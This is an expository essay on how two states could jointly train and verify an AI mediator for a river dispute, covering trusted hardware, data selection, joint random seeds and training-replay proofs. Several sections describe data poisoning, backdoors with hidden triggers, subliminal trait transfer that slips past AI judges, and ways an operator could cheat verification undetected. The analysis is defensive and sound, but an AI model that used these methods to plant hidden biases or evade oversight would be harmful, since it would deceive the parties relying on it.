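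A and B lose this advantage when they try to work out what the file does. An expert can trace the circuits of a 6502 chip and say what it will do with any input, but nobody can yet do the same with a model's weights. It is as if, in the random-selection example, A and B could examine every unit but their examination might miss most alterations.

Warhead inspectors can also compare an item with a warhead known to be genuine, but A and B have no existing neutral mediator to use as a reference. They can instead agree on a process for training one and then check that the finished weights came from that process. Replaying the recorded training is the natural way to check this.

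Secrets are no easier to protect when the inspected object is digital. Daley argues that inspection data should be "filterable", meaning that the inspected side can separate the answer about compliance from everything else and can verify what the inspector collected and kept. He regards it as conjecture whether monitoring of AI computing could achieve this against a hostile state. If the inspected state restricts access out of fear, more uncertainty remains, and the other state then asks for more access. A and B could repeat this cycle over their confidential training data. Their case is easier than the superpowers' only insofar as they choose data both are willing to show.

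Treaties and laboratory reports show that the inspection regimes that worked mostly did not need a chip that both sides trusted. This is a narrower finding than the claim, made by some designers of AI verification schemes, that Washington and Moscow negotiated for decades without ever agreeing on such a chip. At nuclear tests, the visiting side ran its own instruments. Sandia's station sent data that the host was free to read, and Open Skies gave both sides the images. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. A jointly trusted processor becomes necessary when a machine must handle data that the inspector may not see. Such processors have been prototyped and demonstrated, but no treaty has yet relied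 on one.

A and B will need trusted processors to carry out the 10,000 training steps and, later, to run the mediator while it holds both sides' confidential information. The chips for both tasks contain billions of transistors, and no 1975 processor can replace them. Each state can compute the fingerprints on its own equipment. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states could build a jointly verified data centre and special-purpose checking hardware within a few years of serious effort.

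## Agreeing on the specification, the base model and the data

Even a data centre that both states trusted would only carry out the training it was given, so A and B need a training specification that leaves the operator nothing to decide. If two competent teams could follow the specification and still make different choices, whoever runs the training will make those choices, perhaps in one side's favour.

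Besides examples to learn from, the specification will probably name a grading model, also known as a reward model. In this part of training the mediator writes several answers to a question, the grading model scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A state that controlled any one item in the specification could tilt the result:

| Item | How one state could tilt it |
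|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | A asks for proposals that "minimise disruption", which protects the present use of the river |
| Fairness rule | B insists on division by population |
| Base model | Either state picks a model that learned mostly from its own press |
| Data | A supplies past settlements in which upstream states did well |
| Grading model | A picks one that gives high scores to arguments from historic use |
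| Code | B's engineers cut long documents short, and A's best claims come at the end of long documents |
| Settings | The state that the base model favours asks for small adjustments, so that more of the lean survives |
| Stopping rule | A state compares the versions saved during training and declares the most favourable one finished |
| Random seeds | A state tries thousands in private and keeps the best |

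A and B can separate the technical choices from the political ones by asking whether each state would change its answer if it moved to the other end of the river. A would stop favouring historic use if it were downstream. The fairness rule is therefore a political choice that restates the dispute, and so are the intended behaviour and most choices of data. The number of examples per training step is technical, because neither state's position on the river gives it a reason to prefer eight over ten.

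Once somebody knows whom a technical choice helps, they can make it for that reason. Suppose the training program saves 20 versions of the mediator, and each departs from the agreed standard by a random amount with a standard deviation of one unit of water. A state that picks the most favourable version gains about 1.9 units on average without tampering with anything, though the real gain would be smaller because versions from one run resemble each other. A rule to stop training after step 10,000 removes this choice. Engineers should fix the rule, the code and the settings before anybody trains a trial mediator on the river dispute, perhaps by testing them on an unrelated dispute about fishing.

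The fairness rule is harder to agree on. If A and B could agree on division by population, they would have little left to mediate, so they are more likely to sign something looser. The 1997 United Nations convention on international watercourses, for example, requires states to share rivers equitably and lists factors to consider, including population and existing uses, but does not fix their weights. Loose rules are hard to enforce. If the specification says only that A's share must lie between 30 and 60 units, a mediator that always proposes 59 complies with it. A and B could tighten the rule by inventing 200 disputes and agreeing on an acceptable range for each. They may find it easier to agree on invented disputes than on real ones, especially if A is downstream in half of them.

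Grading models deserve more attention than they get. Two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre built Apertus, a language model whose entire training is public. They wrote a charter of principles for controversial questions and used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score from 1 to 9 how well answers followed it (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). How Apertus answers political questions therefore depends partly on how a Chinese model interprets Swiss principles. To check the grader, the team had Qwen3-32B make a good answer progressively worse and compared the scores with the known order. This check could expose a grader that cannot tell good answers from bad ones, but not one that gives higher scores to a particular country's position when both answers are well written. A and B should therefore also put their grader through a swap test.

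### How much of the base model's making is public

| | Closed | Open-weight | Fully documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | GPT, Claude | Llama, Qwen | Olmo, Apertus, Marin |
| What the developer releases | Access through its own service | The finished weights | Weights, training data, code, recipes and intermediate versions |
| What A and B can examine | Answers | Answers and weights | Answers, weights and the text the model learned from |

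A closed model is a poor choice because its developer keeps the weights private. A and B could not compute a fingerprint of the weights, and the developer could change them at any time. Some developers will fine-tune a closed model on a customer's data, but the customer cannot see how they do it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used open-weight models because OpenAI gives no details of its fine-tuning procedures.

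With an open-weight model, A and B can hold identical copies, but they learn little about where the model came from. Hernández-Cano and colleagues observe that developers of such models often reveal hardly anything about the training data beyond its size. Careful records of the fine-tuning do not fill this gap. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an effort to build a fully open search agent, does not count an earlier agent called DR Tulu as fully open, because its developers published their own training pipeline but started from a model whose pretraining data and recipes were not fully available. A mediator built on Llama would have the same defect, since its pretraining would be undocumented even if all 10,000 fine-tuning steps were recorded.

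Fully documented models disclose much more. *Olmo 3* (2025) says its release includes every stage, saved version, data point and dependency that went into the model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) says developers should open their weights, data, code, recipes and values. With these materials, A and B could search the pretraining data for every document about their river and count how many came from each side's newspapers and ministries. They should also check the dependencies, because a fully documented model may have been trained using models that are only open-weight. Apertus learned how to respond on uncontroversial topics from a grading model built on Meta's Llama, and on controversial topics from Qwen.

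Models this open tend to be less capable, though the gap may be narrowing. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured 65% for the larger Apertus base model, against 76% for a Llama model of the same size and 83% for a slightly larger Qwen model. *Apertus 1.5* reports that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, found real uses and more than four million downloads, but also weaknesses on key tasks. However, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model that matches or beats open-weight models that use a similar number of weights for each word. A and B should probably accept a somewhat weaker model as long as it can follow a complicated negotiation, because a mediator that misunderstands B's hydrology report could do as much harm as one that is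 biased against B.

Documentation also has limits. Apertus learned from 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which would take one person about 80,000 years to read without a break. Documentation can be wrong, too. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used PolyPythia, a family of small public models. Some of these models were supposed to start from different random seeds, which set their initial weights, but the researchers found otherwise and had to retrain two themselves. A and B would therefore need to test the documentation of whichever model they chose, but an open-weight model would give them much less to test.

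### Why agreed fine-tuning does not clear an inherited leaning

If the published model has a national leaning, 10,000 steps of training approved by both A and B may correct it only on the topics the training examples cover. Suppose the base model gives upstream states four units too many in every kind of water question, and the agreed examples all concern yearly allocations. Training will probably remove the lean from yearly allocations. But no step measures the lean in questions about flood damage or the cost of repairing the dam, so nothing specifically reduces it there.

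It might shrink anyway, because fine-tuning often changes behaviour well beyond the examples. Those wider changes can also be harmful. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that began to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. A and B could reduce the risk by covering every kind of question they expect to raise, but disputes tend to produce unexpected ones. Deliberately planted behaviour is even harder to remove. Whoever planted it can tie it to a trigger that the agreed examples never contain, and researchers have built models whose hidden behaviour survived later safety training.

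The states could avoid inheriting anything from an existing model by pretraining their own from random weights. Pretraining Apertus took up to 4,096 processors, and A and B would have to agree on trillions of words of training data instead of millions. An easier precaution is to use a model whose fingerprint was public before anyone proposed the mediator. Nobody could have altered that model for this purpose, although a state might have seeded the internet with favourable text for years. The two governments could list five such models, let each strike two, and use the one that remains. Each state could then exclude the two models it most distrusts, but neither could dictate the choice.

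### Writing the rules of behaviour

AI developers already write long documents about how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These are useful templates because they cover matters that diplomats might forget, including what the model should do when instructions conflict. But each company wrote its document for its own product, and neither A nor B had a say in it.

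The Swiss charter comes closer to a public document. It has 11 articles, which its drafters based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. The developers asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral answers, 97.3% of responses were favourable on average. The article on giving professional advice was the least popular, at 92.6%. The developers also plan to let other institutions and the public help revise the text.

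This high agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the articles ask for clear, accurate, respectful and fair answers, and almost nobody wants the opposite. In a separate exercise, the residents ranked the articles on resolving value conflicts and on collective decisions relatively low in importance, though a mediator would need these two most. If A's and B's citizens drafted a charter together, they might well endorse "fair use of the river" by a similar margin but mean incompatible things by it. Public drafting could still make the text harder for a later government to disown.

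Another approach uses a text that the states have ratified. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that generally obey the state that deploys them but refuse to violate a designated treaty. The treaty is a stable, certified reference text, and states could use such agents to commit themselves to future conduct. The article is mainly about agents that do economic, logistical or military work for one state, and mostly leaves out AI that helps negotiate treaties. A and B would have to adapt the idea, because a mediator works for two states and cannot loyally obey both. Their treaty could say that the mediator follows joint instructions, ignores any instruction from one state that would affect the other's treatment, and never makes a proposal outside the agreed fairness rule.

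Somebody must then interpret the treaty. Suppose it entitles B to extra water in a "dry year". B thinks this means any year with below-average rainfall, while A thinks it means the driest year in ten. *Treaty-Following AI* considers two ways to handle such questions. The agents could apply the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Or the states could write special rules of interpretation and set up their own arbitral body.

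The default rules would not help much with "dry year", which has no ordinary meaning that is precise enough. They would also leave the interpretation to the mediator, which in practice means leaving it to the people who write its training examples. If the examples call every below-average year dry, the mediator will learn B's interpretation regardless of the treaty's wording. A joint panel is therefore better, provided it rules on as many disputed terms as possible before training and the states add its rulings to the specification. The panel can still rule on new questions after training, but the mediator will have to receive those rulings as written instructions because its weights will be fixed.

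A good specification does not guarantee that the model will behave well. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss designing AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of the time, with substantial effort and a few years of research, but possibly extremely difficult for more capable ones.

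### Choosing the data together

The fine-tuning data is small enough for people to read. If each of the 10,000 steps uses ten new examples, A and B need 100,000 in total. If each example is 500 words long, a team of ten could read them all in about ten weeks.

A and B could begin by nominating 60,000 examples each and striking 10,000 of the other's, which leaves the 100,000 they need. Strikes let each state remove the examples it finds most offensive without having to persuade anyone. They work less well against a slight tilt spread over the whole collection, because striking a sixth of the other side's examples leaves the tilt in the rest. Equal numbers also don't ensure equal influence. If A nominates detailed, varied cases and B nominates 60,000 versions of the same speech, the mediator will learn more from A's examples.

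Next, people from both states write or approve a label for each example. The label is the answer that a good mediator would have given in the case described. If they drop every example on which they can't agree, which is the easy course, they will lose the hard ones, such as whether a new dam upstream counts as an existing use. The finished mediator will then have learned nothing from A and B about those questions, and its answers to them will depend on the base model's earlier training. It would be better to send these cases to the joint panel or, failing that, to include an answer that sets out both positions and recommends neither.

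Somebody also has to hold the data in the meantime. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public data trust, whose trustees would collect training data, license it to AI companies and check that those companies used nothing else. The proposed trust is national, has a duty to the public interest and is meant to give the public some bargaining power over commercial developers. A joint version would also suit A and B, but it would need equal numbers of trustees from each state and a rule for breaking ties. The trustees would keep the only official copy of the data, record every change and publish the fingerprint when the collection was complete.

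Reading a sample is not enough, because a few hundred documents can plant a behaviour in a model even when mixed with far more harmless ones. Suppose one state slips 250 such documents into the 100,000. If the other reads 100 at random, it has a 78% chance of seeing none of them. If it reads 1,000, the chance falls to 8%, but it will typically see only two or three and must recognise them as odd.

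AI monitors can read all the data in hours. Each state should choose and run its own, because a compromised monitor would pass the documents it should flag. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent examples, people will have about 1,000 false alarms to review, which is manageable. Documents that look innocent to every reader, human or machine, are a more serious problem.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

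In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. Then they fine-tune a student model, usually a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining replies and ask it to name its favourite animal. One student model that Feng and colleagues trained on 25,800 of these lists answered "cat" 87% of the time.

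A partial explanation comes from geometry. Think of a model's weights as a point in space. The bias moves the teacher a short distance $\varepsilon$ from the base model in some direction $\Delta$ of length 1. The student starts at the base model, and training on the teacher's numbers moves it by a small step $\delta$. As *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the student ends up closer to the teacher if $\delta$ points even partly along $\Delta$ and is small enough. The squared distance between them changes by

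$$\|\delta\|^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta\cdot\Delta.$$

Real models have billions of weights, but two are enough to show the effect. Let $\varepsilon = 1$, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.1, 0.3)$. Most of the student's movement is unrelated to the bias, yet its squared distance from the cat-loving teacher changes by $0.01 + 0.09 - 0.2 = -0.1$, so the student has moved closer. When a student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, its weights tend to move in the direction that made the teacher produce them. This argument requires the student and teacher to share a starting point, since the same direction may have a quite different effect in an unrelated model.

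Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. The 87% came from low-rank adaptation, a popular form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. When Feng and colleagues let all the weights change, the student named cats only 3% of the time. Nief and colleagues had concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of low-rank adaptation, but the later evidence is against this. Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning needs far more data to pass on the trait, and Tang and colleagues produced the effect with full fine-tuning in a small model. A and B should also be wary of settings that sound cautious, because Feng and colleagues found that penalties for straying from the original weights made the hidden influence stronger.

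Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. During fine-tuning, the student had a standing instruction saying it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, it mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals. When the instruction named Qwen instead, the figure was about 1%. A tester who used the wrong instruction would have missed this preference, so A and B should write the mediator's standing instruction into the specification and test the mediator with it.

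A shared base model is not strictly necessary for a teacher's preference to transfer to a student, but it makes the transfer far stronger. Tang and colleagues trained many small students on number lists and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students met this threshold, and the typical increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had been pretrained on their data in a different order, 19% met it, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. These were animal preferences in models much smaller than any plausible mediator, so the percentages should not be read as forecasts for a water dispute.

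An unrelated teacher is not always safe. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of on text it had written. Students from the same model as the teacher then had no consistent advantage over the others. A few hundred distinct texts also produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Preferences can pass between model families through ordinary prose too. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions. Researchers remove every answer in which an AI judge, told what to look for, finds even a subtle sign of the preference, but the student still picks it up. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found faint traces in such data, and that people and AI judges can often identify these traces by reading the data. Monitors can therefore look for them, at least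 when the teacher comes from another family.

The origin of machine-written data therefore matters as much as its content. B might use a model to draft 20,000 routine summaries of rainfall records, and A's experts might verify every figure. The summaries could still bias the mediator if B had drafted them with a copy of the agreed base model that it had first trained to favour downstream states. Testing that copy would not reliably show how much bias the summaries could pass on. Tang and colleagues found that the measured preference of a teacher, the model that writes the data, only partly predicted how much of that preference it passed on. One change in the wording of the teacher's training documents strengthened its preference but weakened the transfer.

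The simplest rule is to admit only text that people wrote, preferably records older than language models. Old treaties, court judgments and minutes of river commissions would qualify. If A and B need more text, they should jointly generate it with an agreed model that is unrelated to the base model, and record the instructions and random seed for every document. The same rule should cover machine-written translations and summaries, which are easy to overlook.

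Even human text carries some risk, because somebody has to select it. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers used a biased model to decide which items in an existing collection to keep, and training on the selection passed on the bias. If A and B nominate items from archives, each should therefore disclose how it chose them, and neither should use a private model to choose or strike items. Drawing at random from an agreed public archive would be safer.

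### A random seed that neither side can choose

A and B should produce the random seed together by each choosing a number and adding the two. They should exchange hash commitments to their numbers before revealing them, because otherwise whoever revealed second could choose the total.

Suppose the seed is to be a number from 0 to 9,999. A secretly picks $a$ = 7,312 and B secretly picks $b$ = 4,905. Each writes down its name, its number and a long string of random characters, and sends the other the fingerprint of this text. Only when both fingerprints have arrived do they reveal the texts. Each checks the other's text against its fingerprint, and they combine the numbers:

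$$s = (a + b) \bmod 10{,}000 = 12{,}217 \bmod 10{,}000 = 2{,}217.$$

When A committed to its number, it knew nothing about B's. Whatever seed A wanted, only one value of $b$ would have produced it, so if B picked at random, A had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting that seed. The same holds for B if A picked at random. Each state can therefore be sure that the seed is random as long as it picked its own number at random, whatever the other did. The names in the text stop B from sending A's fingerprint back as its own and later repeating A's number.

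One state has to reveal its number first, which gives the other an advantage. Once B has seen A's number, 7,312, it knows that the seed will be 2,217, while A does not. If B dislikes this seed, it can claim a computer failure and ask to start again. If half of all seeds favour B slightly and B can tell which, one restart raises its chance of a favourable seed from 50% to 75%. Cryptographers have proved that two parties cannot entirely remove this kind of advantage by exchanging messages without outside help.

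In practice, A and B can make refusing to reveal nearly useless to B. B would have to train a mediator with a seed to find out whether it is favourable, which takes hours or days, so the states should allow only a few minutes to reveal. They should also use 256-bit numbers, because with only 10,000 possible seeds, a rich state could try them all beforehand and list the ones it liked. Before the draw, each state could also split its text into two pieces, neither of which reveals anything alone, and leave them with separate depositaries. If B then refuses to reveal, the depositaries combine B's pieces and the draw goes ahead without B's cooperation. If the pieces do not match B's fingerprint, the treaty should count that as a refusal to take part, and B should not get a second draw.

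A and B need to draw one random seed for generating the machine-written data and another for training. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the data affected subliminal learning much more than the seed used in training. The training seed must be drawn last, after both states have signed the fingerprints of the base model, data, code and settings. If B could still replace a few examples once it knew the seed, it could privately train with different replacements until it found a mediator it liked.

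## Proving that the agreed training produced the model

After A and B have signed the fingerprints and drawn the random seeds, an operator runs the 10,000 training steps and hands over a file of weights. The weights would look much the same whether they came from exactly the training the states agreed on or from that training plus a few hundred documents that only A has seen.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) considers a prover, who has trained a model, and a verifier, who wants to know what data went into it. A proof of training data is a procedure by which the verifier, with high probability, accepts a true report of the data and rejects any false one, even if the prover used more computing power on the deception than on the training. In the river dispute, the operator is the prover, and A and B are verifiers who do not trust each other,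 so each must be able to run the procedure without the other's help.

The verifier could repeat the whole training and compare the results. Choi and colleagues reject this as a general solution, because a government that checked every developer this way would need as much computing power as all the developers together. A and B have only one short run to check, so it may be practical for them.

### Checking a run from its transcript

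The cheaper approach uses a training transcript, a record detailed enough for others to repeat any part of the run. For the mediator it could work like this:

1. Before training, both states sign the fingerprints of the base model, data, code and settings. The joint random seed then fixes the order of the examples.
2. During training, the operator saves the weights every 100 steps, together with the running averages that the training program uses to size its adjustments. It sends both states the fingerprint of each save at once.
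3. After the last step, A and B draw some of the 100 segments by lot.
4. Suppose the lot picks steps 4,301 to 4,400. Each state loads the weights saved after step 4,300, runs the next 100 steps on its own computer, and compares the result with the weights saved after step 4,400.

The lot has to be drawn after the fingerprints are fixed, because an operator who knew which segments the states would check could train honestly in those and cheat in the others. The saved weights let the states check a late segment without repeating everything before it. Each segment starts where the previous one ended, so if all 100 are correct, the whole run is correct. For a model with 70 billion weights, the saves would take up about 70 terabytes of disk space, which is manageable.

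Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced a scheme of this kind, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. They wanted model owners to be able to prove that they had done the work of training their models, so the scheme only had to resist cheats who used less computing power than the original training. Other researchers soon found ways to fake the transcripts.

Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard. The transcript must be faithful, meaning the reported training leads from each save to the next. It must also be unique, meaning the prover cannot find other data that would lead to the same final weights. Without the second condition, a dishonest prover could claim that training started from weights identical to the finished ones and report whatever harmless data it liked. A and B have already prevented this by fixing the base model's fingerprint.

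A prover might also construct documents that push the weights towards a chosen target. This requires knowing what the weights will be when training reaches each document. Choi and colleagues therefore compute the random seed from the data, so changing one character reshuffles all the documents. Their prover can still try several seeds, which is not possible when the parties draw the seed jointly.

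Choi and colleagues' main invention is a test based on the model's memory. A model predicts a document slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. If its average error is 3.0 on documents it has never seen and 2.9 on documents from the latest segment, its memory of that segment is 0.1. The verifier checks whether each save shows the strongest memory of the segment that supposedly came just before it. Choi and colleagues tried this on a language model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps and saved every 1,000. By testing 1% of the data, they could detect fake saves made by blending two real ones, and flag segments in which the trainer had skipped as few as 5% of the documents. The new tests took about 1.3% as much computation as the training.

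The test can only check whether the model has memorised documents the verifier already knows about, which leaves a serious gap. Large undeclared additions move the weights further than they should, so the verifier can pick out those segments for replay. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few segments would escape detection, and that their method cannot yet find planted backdoors. This kind of cheating is the greatest threat to A and B, because a few hundred documents can plant a behaviour. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces some of its own training data during training, and this would include the mediator's training with a grading model.

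### How many steps to replay

Replay can catch small additions, but only in the steps that somebody replays. Suppose the operator altered $k$ of the $N$ steps, and the states replay $m$ steps chosen at random. Each altered step escapes with probability $1 - m/N$, so the chance of catching at least one is approximately

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^k.$$

With $N$ = 10,000, this gives:

| Steps altered | 100 replayed | 1,000 replayed | 3,000 replayed | All replayed |
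|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% | 100% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% | 100% |

Replaying a random sample of training steps is much more likely to catch an operator who cheats throughout the run than one who cheats in only a few steps. At ten examples per step, an operator could plant 250 documents in 25 steps. Replaying 100 steps would catch this 22% of the time, and replaying 1,000 would catch it 93%.

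These figures assume that the states can select individual steps to replay. If the operator saves the weights only every 100 steps, the states have to replay whole segments, and all ten altered steps may be in the same segment. Replaying ten of the 100 segments still means replaying 1,000 steps, but the chance of including the altered segment is only 10%, compared with 65% for steps selected individually.

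An altered step can also do more harm than an honest one, because a dishonest operator can ignore the agreed limits on how far one step moves the weights. A moderate jump might go unnoticed, though an enormous one would stand out, as Choi and colleagues found when they spliced two training runs together.

A 65% chance of exposure might deter a company, which would lose its customers, but a state that expects to control more of a river for decades may take the risk. The simplest way to remove the temptation is for both states to replay all 10,000 steps, which they can probably afford. The agreed data comes to about 67 million tokens, and training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations. An Nvidia H100, a processor introduced in 2022, can do around 400 trillion useful operations a second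 in training, so the whole run is about 20 hours of work for one H100. (The model needs several to fit in memory, and reinforcement learning would add to the total.) Pretraining takes far more computation, so researchers who want to check it have concentrated on sampling.

### Why an honest replay gives different weights

Replay is only useful if honest training gives the same weights each time, but the weights usually differ slightly. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

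AI training mixes number formats that keep about seven digits with one that keeps two or three. Each training step computes a vast number of sums, many with thousands of terms. A graphics processor's design determines how it splits each sum among thousands of parallel lanes, so processors with different designs may add the same numbers in different orders.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes. Some processors round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round after multiplying and again after adding. With three digits, 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 is 0.0021 if the computer rounds once and 0 if it rounds twice. Some chips treat extremely small numbers as zero. Random-number generators from different manufacturers produce different sequences from the same seed.

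Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences carry forward. Even the smallest difference also gives the results different fingerprints, so fingerprints are useless for comparing them.

The problem is worse in reinforcement learning. When the mediator writes a practice answer, the program uses a random number to choose each word according to the model's probabilities. If the probability of "share" is 50.0001% on one machine and 49.9999% on another, the same random number can select "share" on the first and "divide" on the second. The rest of the answer and its score from the grading model may then differ, and training will change the weights differently.

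One remedy is to accept results that are close enough. Let $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ be the weights saved at the start and end of a segment, and let $\hat{W}_i$ be the result of the replay. The proof-of-learning literature measures the error as the distance between the two results, divided by the average distance that the weights moved:

$$\frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)}.$$

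If the weights moved a distance of 2 in both the original run and the replay, and the two results are 0.1 apart, the error is 5%. If honest replays on different machines often have errors of 5%, the states have to accept errors that large, and the operator can hide a change of about that size.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) narrow the tolerance in *OVIG* and apply it to fine-tuning. They compare gradients, the raw adjustments computed in each step, because later operations can mask a difference before it reaches the weights. They measured how much gradients from honest training differ across ten graphics processors and rejected any larger difference. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one designed to stay within the permitted range. Checking random parts of the run added 14.3% to the computation required.

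Su and colleagues designed OVIG for companies that outsource their training. A committee with an honest majority does the replays, and a provider that fails loses a deposit. A committee of only A and B would have no honest majority if either cheated, and no plausible deposit would match the value of the river. OVIG also doesn't try to detect changes within the normal range, and it sometimes rejects honest work, up to 1.1% of the time in one set of tests. A company can tolerate an occasional false alarm, but a false accusation of cheating between A and B might end the mediation.

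A and B could avoid most of the differences by buying identical machines and using the deterministic mode in common training software, which gives the same result every time on the same equipment. But a hidden flaw in the processors' design would then affect the original run and both replays in the same way, so the fingerprints would match despite the flaw. A match between processors from different manufacturers is better evidence, because a saboteur would have had to corrupt both designs to produce the same wrong answer.

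### Open-1B and exact replay

Bitwise reproducibility means getting the same result, to the last bit, on different kinds of hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reported exact replays of both full training and fine-tuning on three kinds of Nvidia graphics processor, with models of up to 117 million weights. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model about 14 times as large as the largest of these, with software for replaying its training on a much wider range of machines.

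Gensyn's software library, RepOps, fixes the choices that normally depend on the hardware. It adds numbers in the same order on every machine, and when it multiplies and then adds, it always rounds after each step. Apple's chips treat very small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes every other chip do the same. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the number of processors sharing the work doesn't affect it. Ordinary processors and Nvidia's chips can differ in the last digit when they divide by three to compute an average, so the training program multiplies by a precomputed value of one third instead.

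Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 H100 processors for about a month. The company published the data, the training code, the weights from every 100th step and a fingerprint for every step. An auditor can replay a step on one computer with an Nvidia graphics processor, an Apple chip, or an ordinary x86 or ARM processor. The audit program rebuilds the exact batch of text from the seed, does the work of the 48 processors one after another, and combines their results in the same order as the original cluster. It then updates the weights and computes a fingerprint, which should match the published one.

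For most of the run, each step took 28 seconds on 48 processors, equivalent to about 22 minutes on one H100 and far longer on an ordinary computer. Replaying the whole run would take a single H100 more than three and a half years, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors each check a few steps.

Donaghy and colleagues report no audits by outsiders. The run stopped and restarted several times, and each time Gensyn repeated some steps from the last save and compared the fingerprints with the earlier ones. This is a useful test of the software, but Gensyn ran it on its own cluster. The run's final fingerprint by itself only identifies the run that Gensyn says took place, and it becomes evidence as other people replay the steps, though Donaghy and colleagues call it definitive proof that the training happened as declared. If one step had been altered, an outsider who replayed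 1,000 steps at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

Exact replay is slow. Open-1B trained about five times more slowly than with an ordinary program on 48 processors, and nearly seven times more slowly on eight, even though Gensyn saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit integers. With the 16-bit numbers that most published models use, reproducible training on eight processors was 12 times slower than normal. At that rate, fine-tuning the mediator would take one H100 about ten days, or sixteen H100s about 15 hours. A and B could easily afford this, but their model would be more than 40 times the size of Open-1B, and software often needs a lot of work before it runs at a larger scale.

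Open-1B would make a poor mediator. It averages 25.4 on a set of standard tests, while an OLMo model of similar size, trained on ten times as much text, averages 31.9. A and B only need its training method, but that method relies on RepOps, a proprietary library. If both states used the library without seeing its code, a fault in it could give them the same wrong answer. They should insist on seeing the code or, better, each write their own version. Once the order of operations and the rounding rules are fixed, two independently written programs should produce identical weights, and a fault in one would show up as a mismatch.

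A mismatch would also be easy to investigate. The operator and both states would each have a list of 10,000 fingerprints, and could compare them to find the first step where their results differed. Engineers from both states could then repeat that step together on several kinds of hardware and compare intermediate results until they found the calculation responsible. A government that wanted to allege cheating would have to point to a particular calculation that anyone could repeat.

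### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method in which the verifier checks records of the training instead of replaying any of it. While the model trains, a second program on the trainer's computers records each step, repeats some steps chosen at random and signs the results. The verifier then checks that the records are consistent with one another. The method is aimed at machine-learning research, where readers cannot afford to repeat the experiments in the papers they read. It can also keep the training technique private.

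Fingerprinting all the weights after every training step added about six seconds per step at Gensyn. Liu and Sharma instead project the weights onto a few fixed directions and fingerprint the smaller result. Suppose one row of a weight matrix contains the numbers 3 and 1, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If a cheat changes the 1 to 1.1, the projection becomes 2.68, and the fingerprint no longer matches. To keep the projection at 2.6, the cheat has to change both numbers together, for example to 3.8 and 0.4.

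Real rows contain thousands of weights, and each row is projected onto several directions. With $l$ suitably random directions, a change that leaves every projection the same must alter at least $l + 1$ weights in the row. Changes to a few weights therefore show up in the fingerprint, while widespread changes are easier to find by comparing individual weights during a replay. Liu and Sharma also used an optimiser to search for altered weights that would escape the fingerprint in a model with 100 million weights, but the fingerprint detected every altered model they report.

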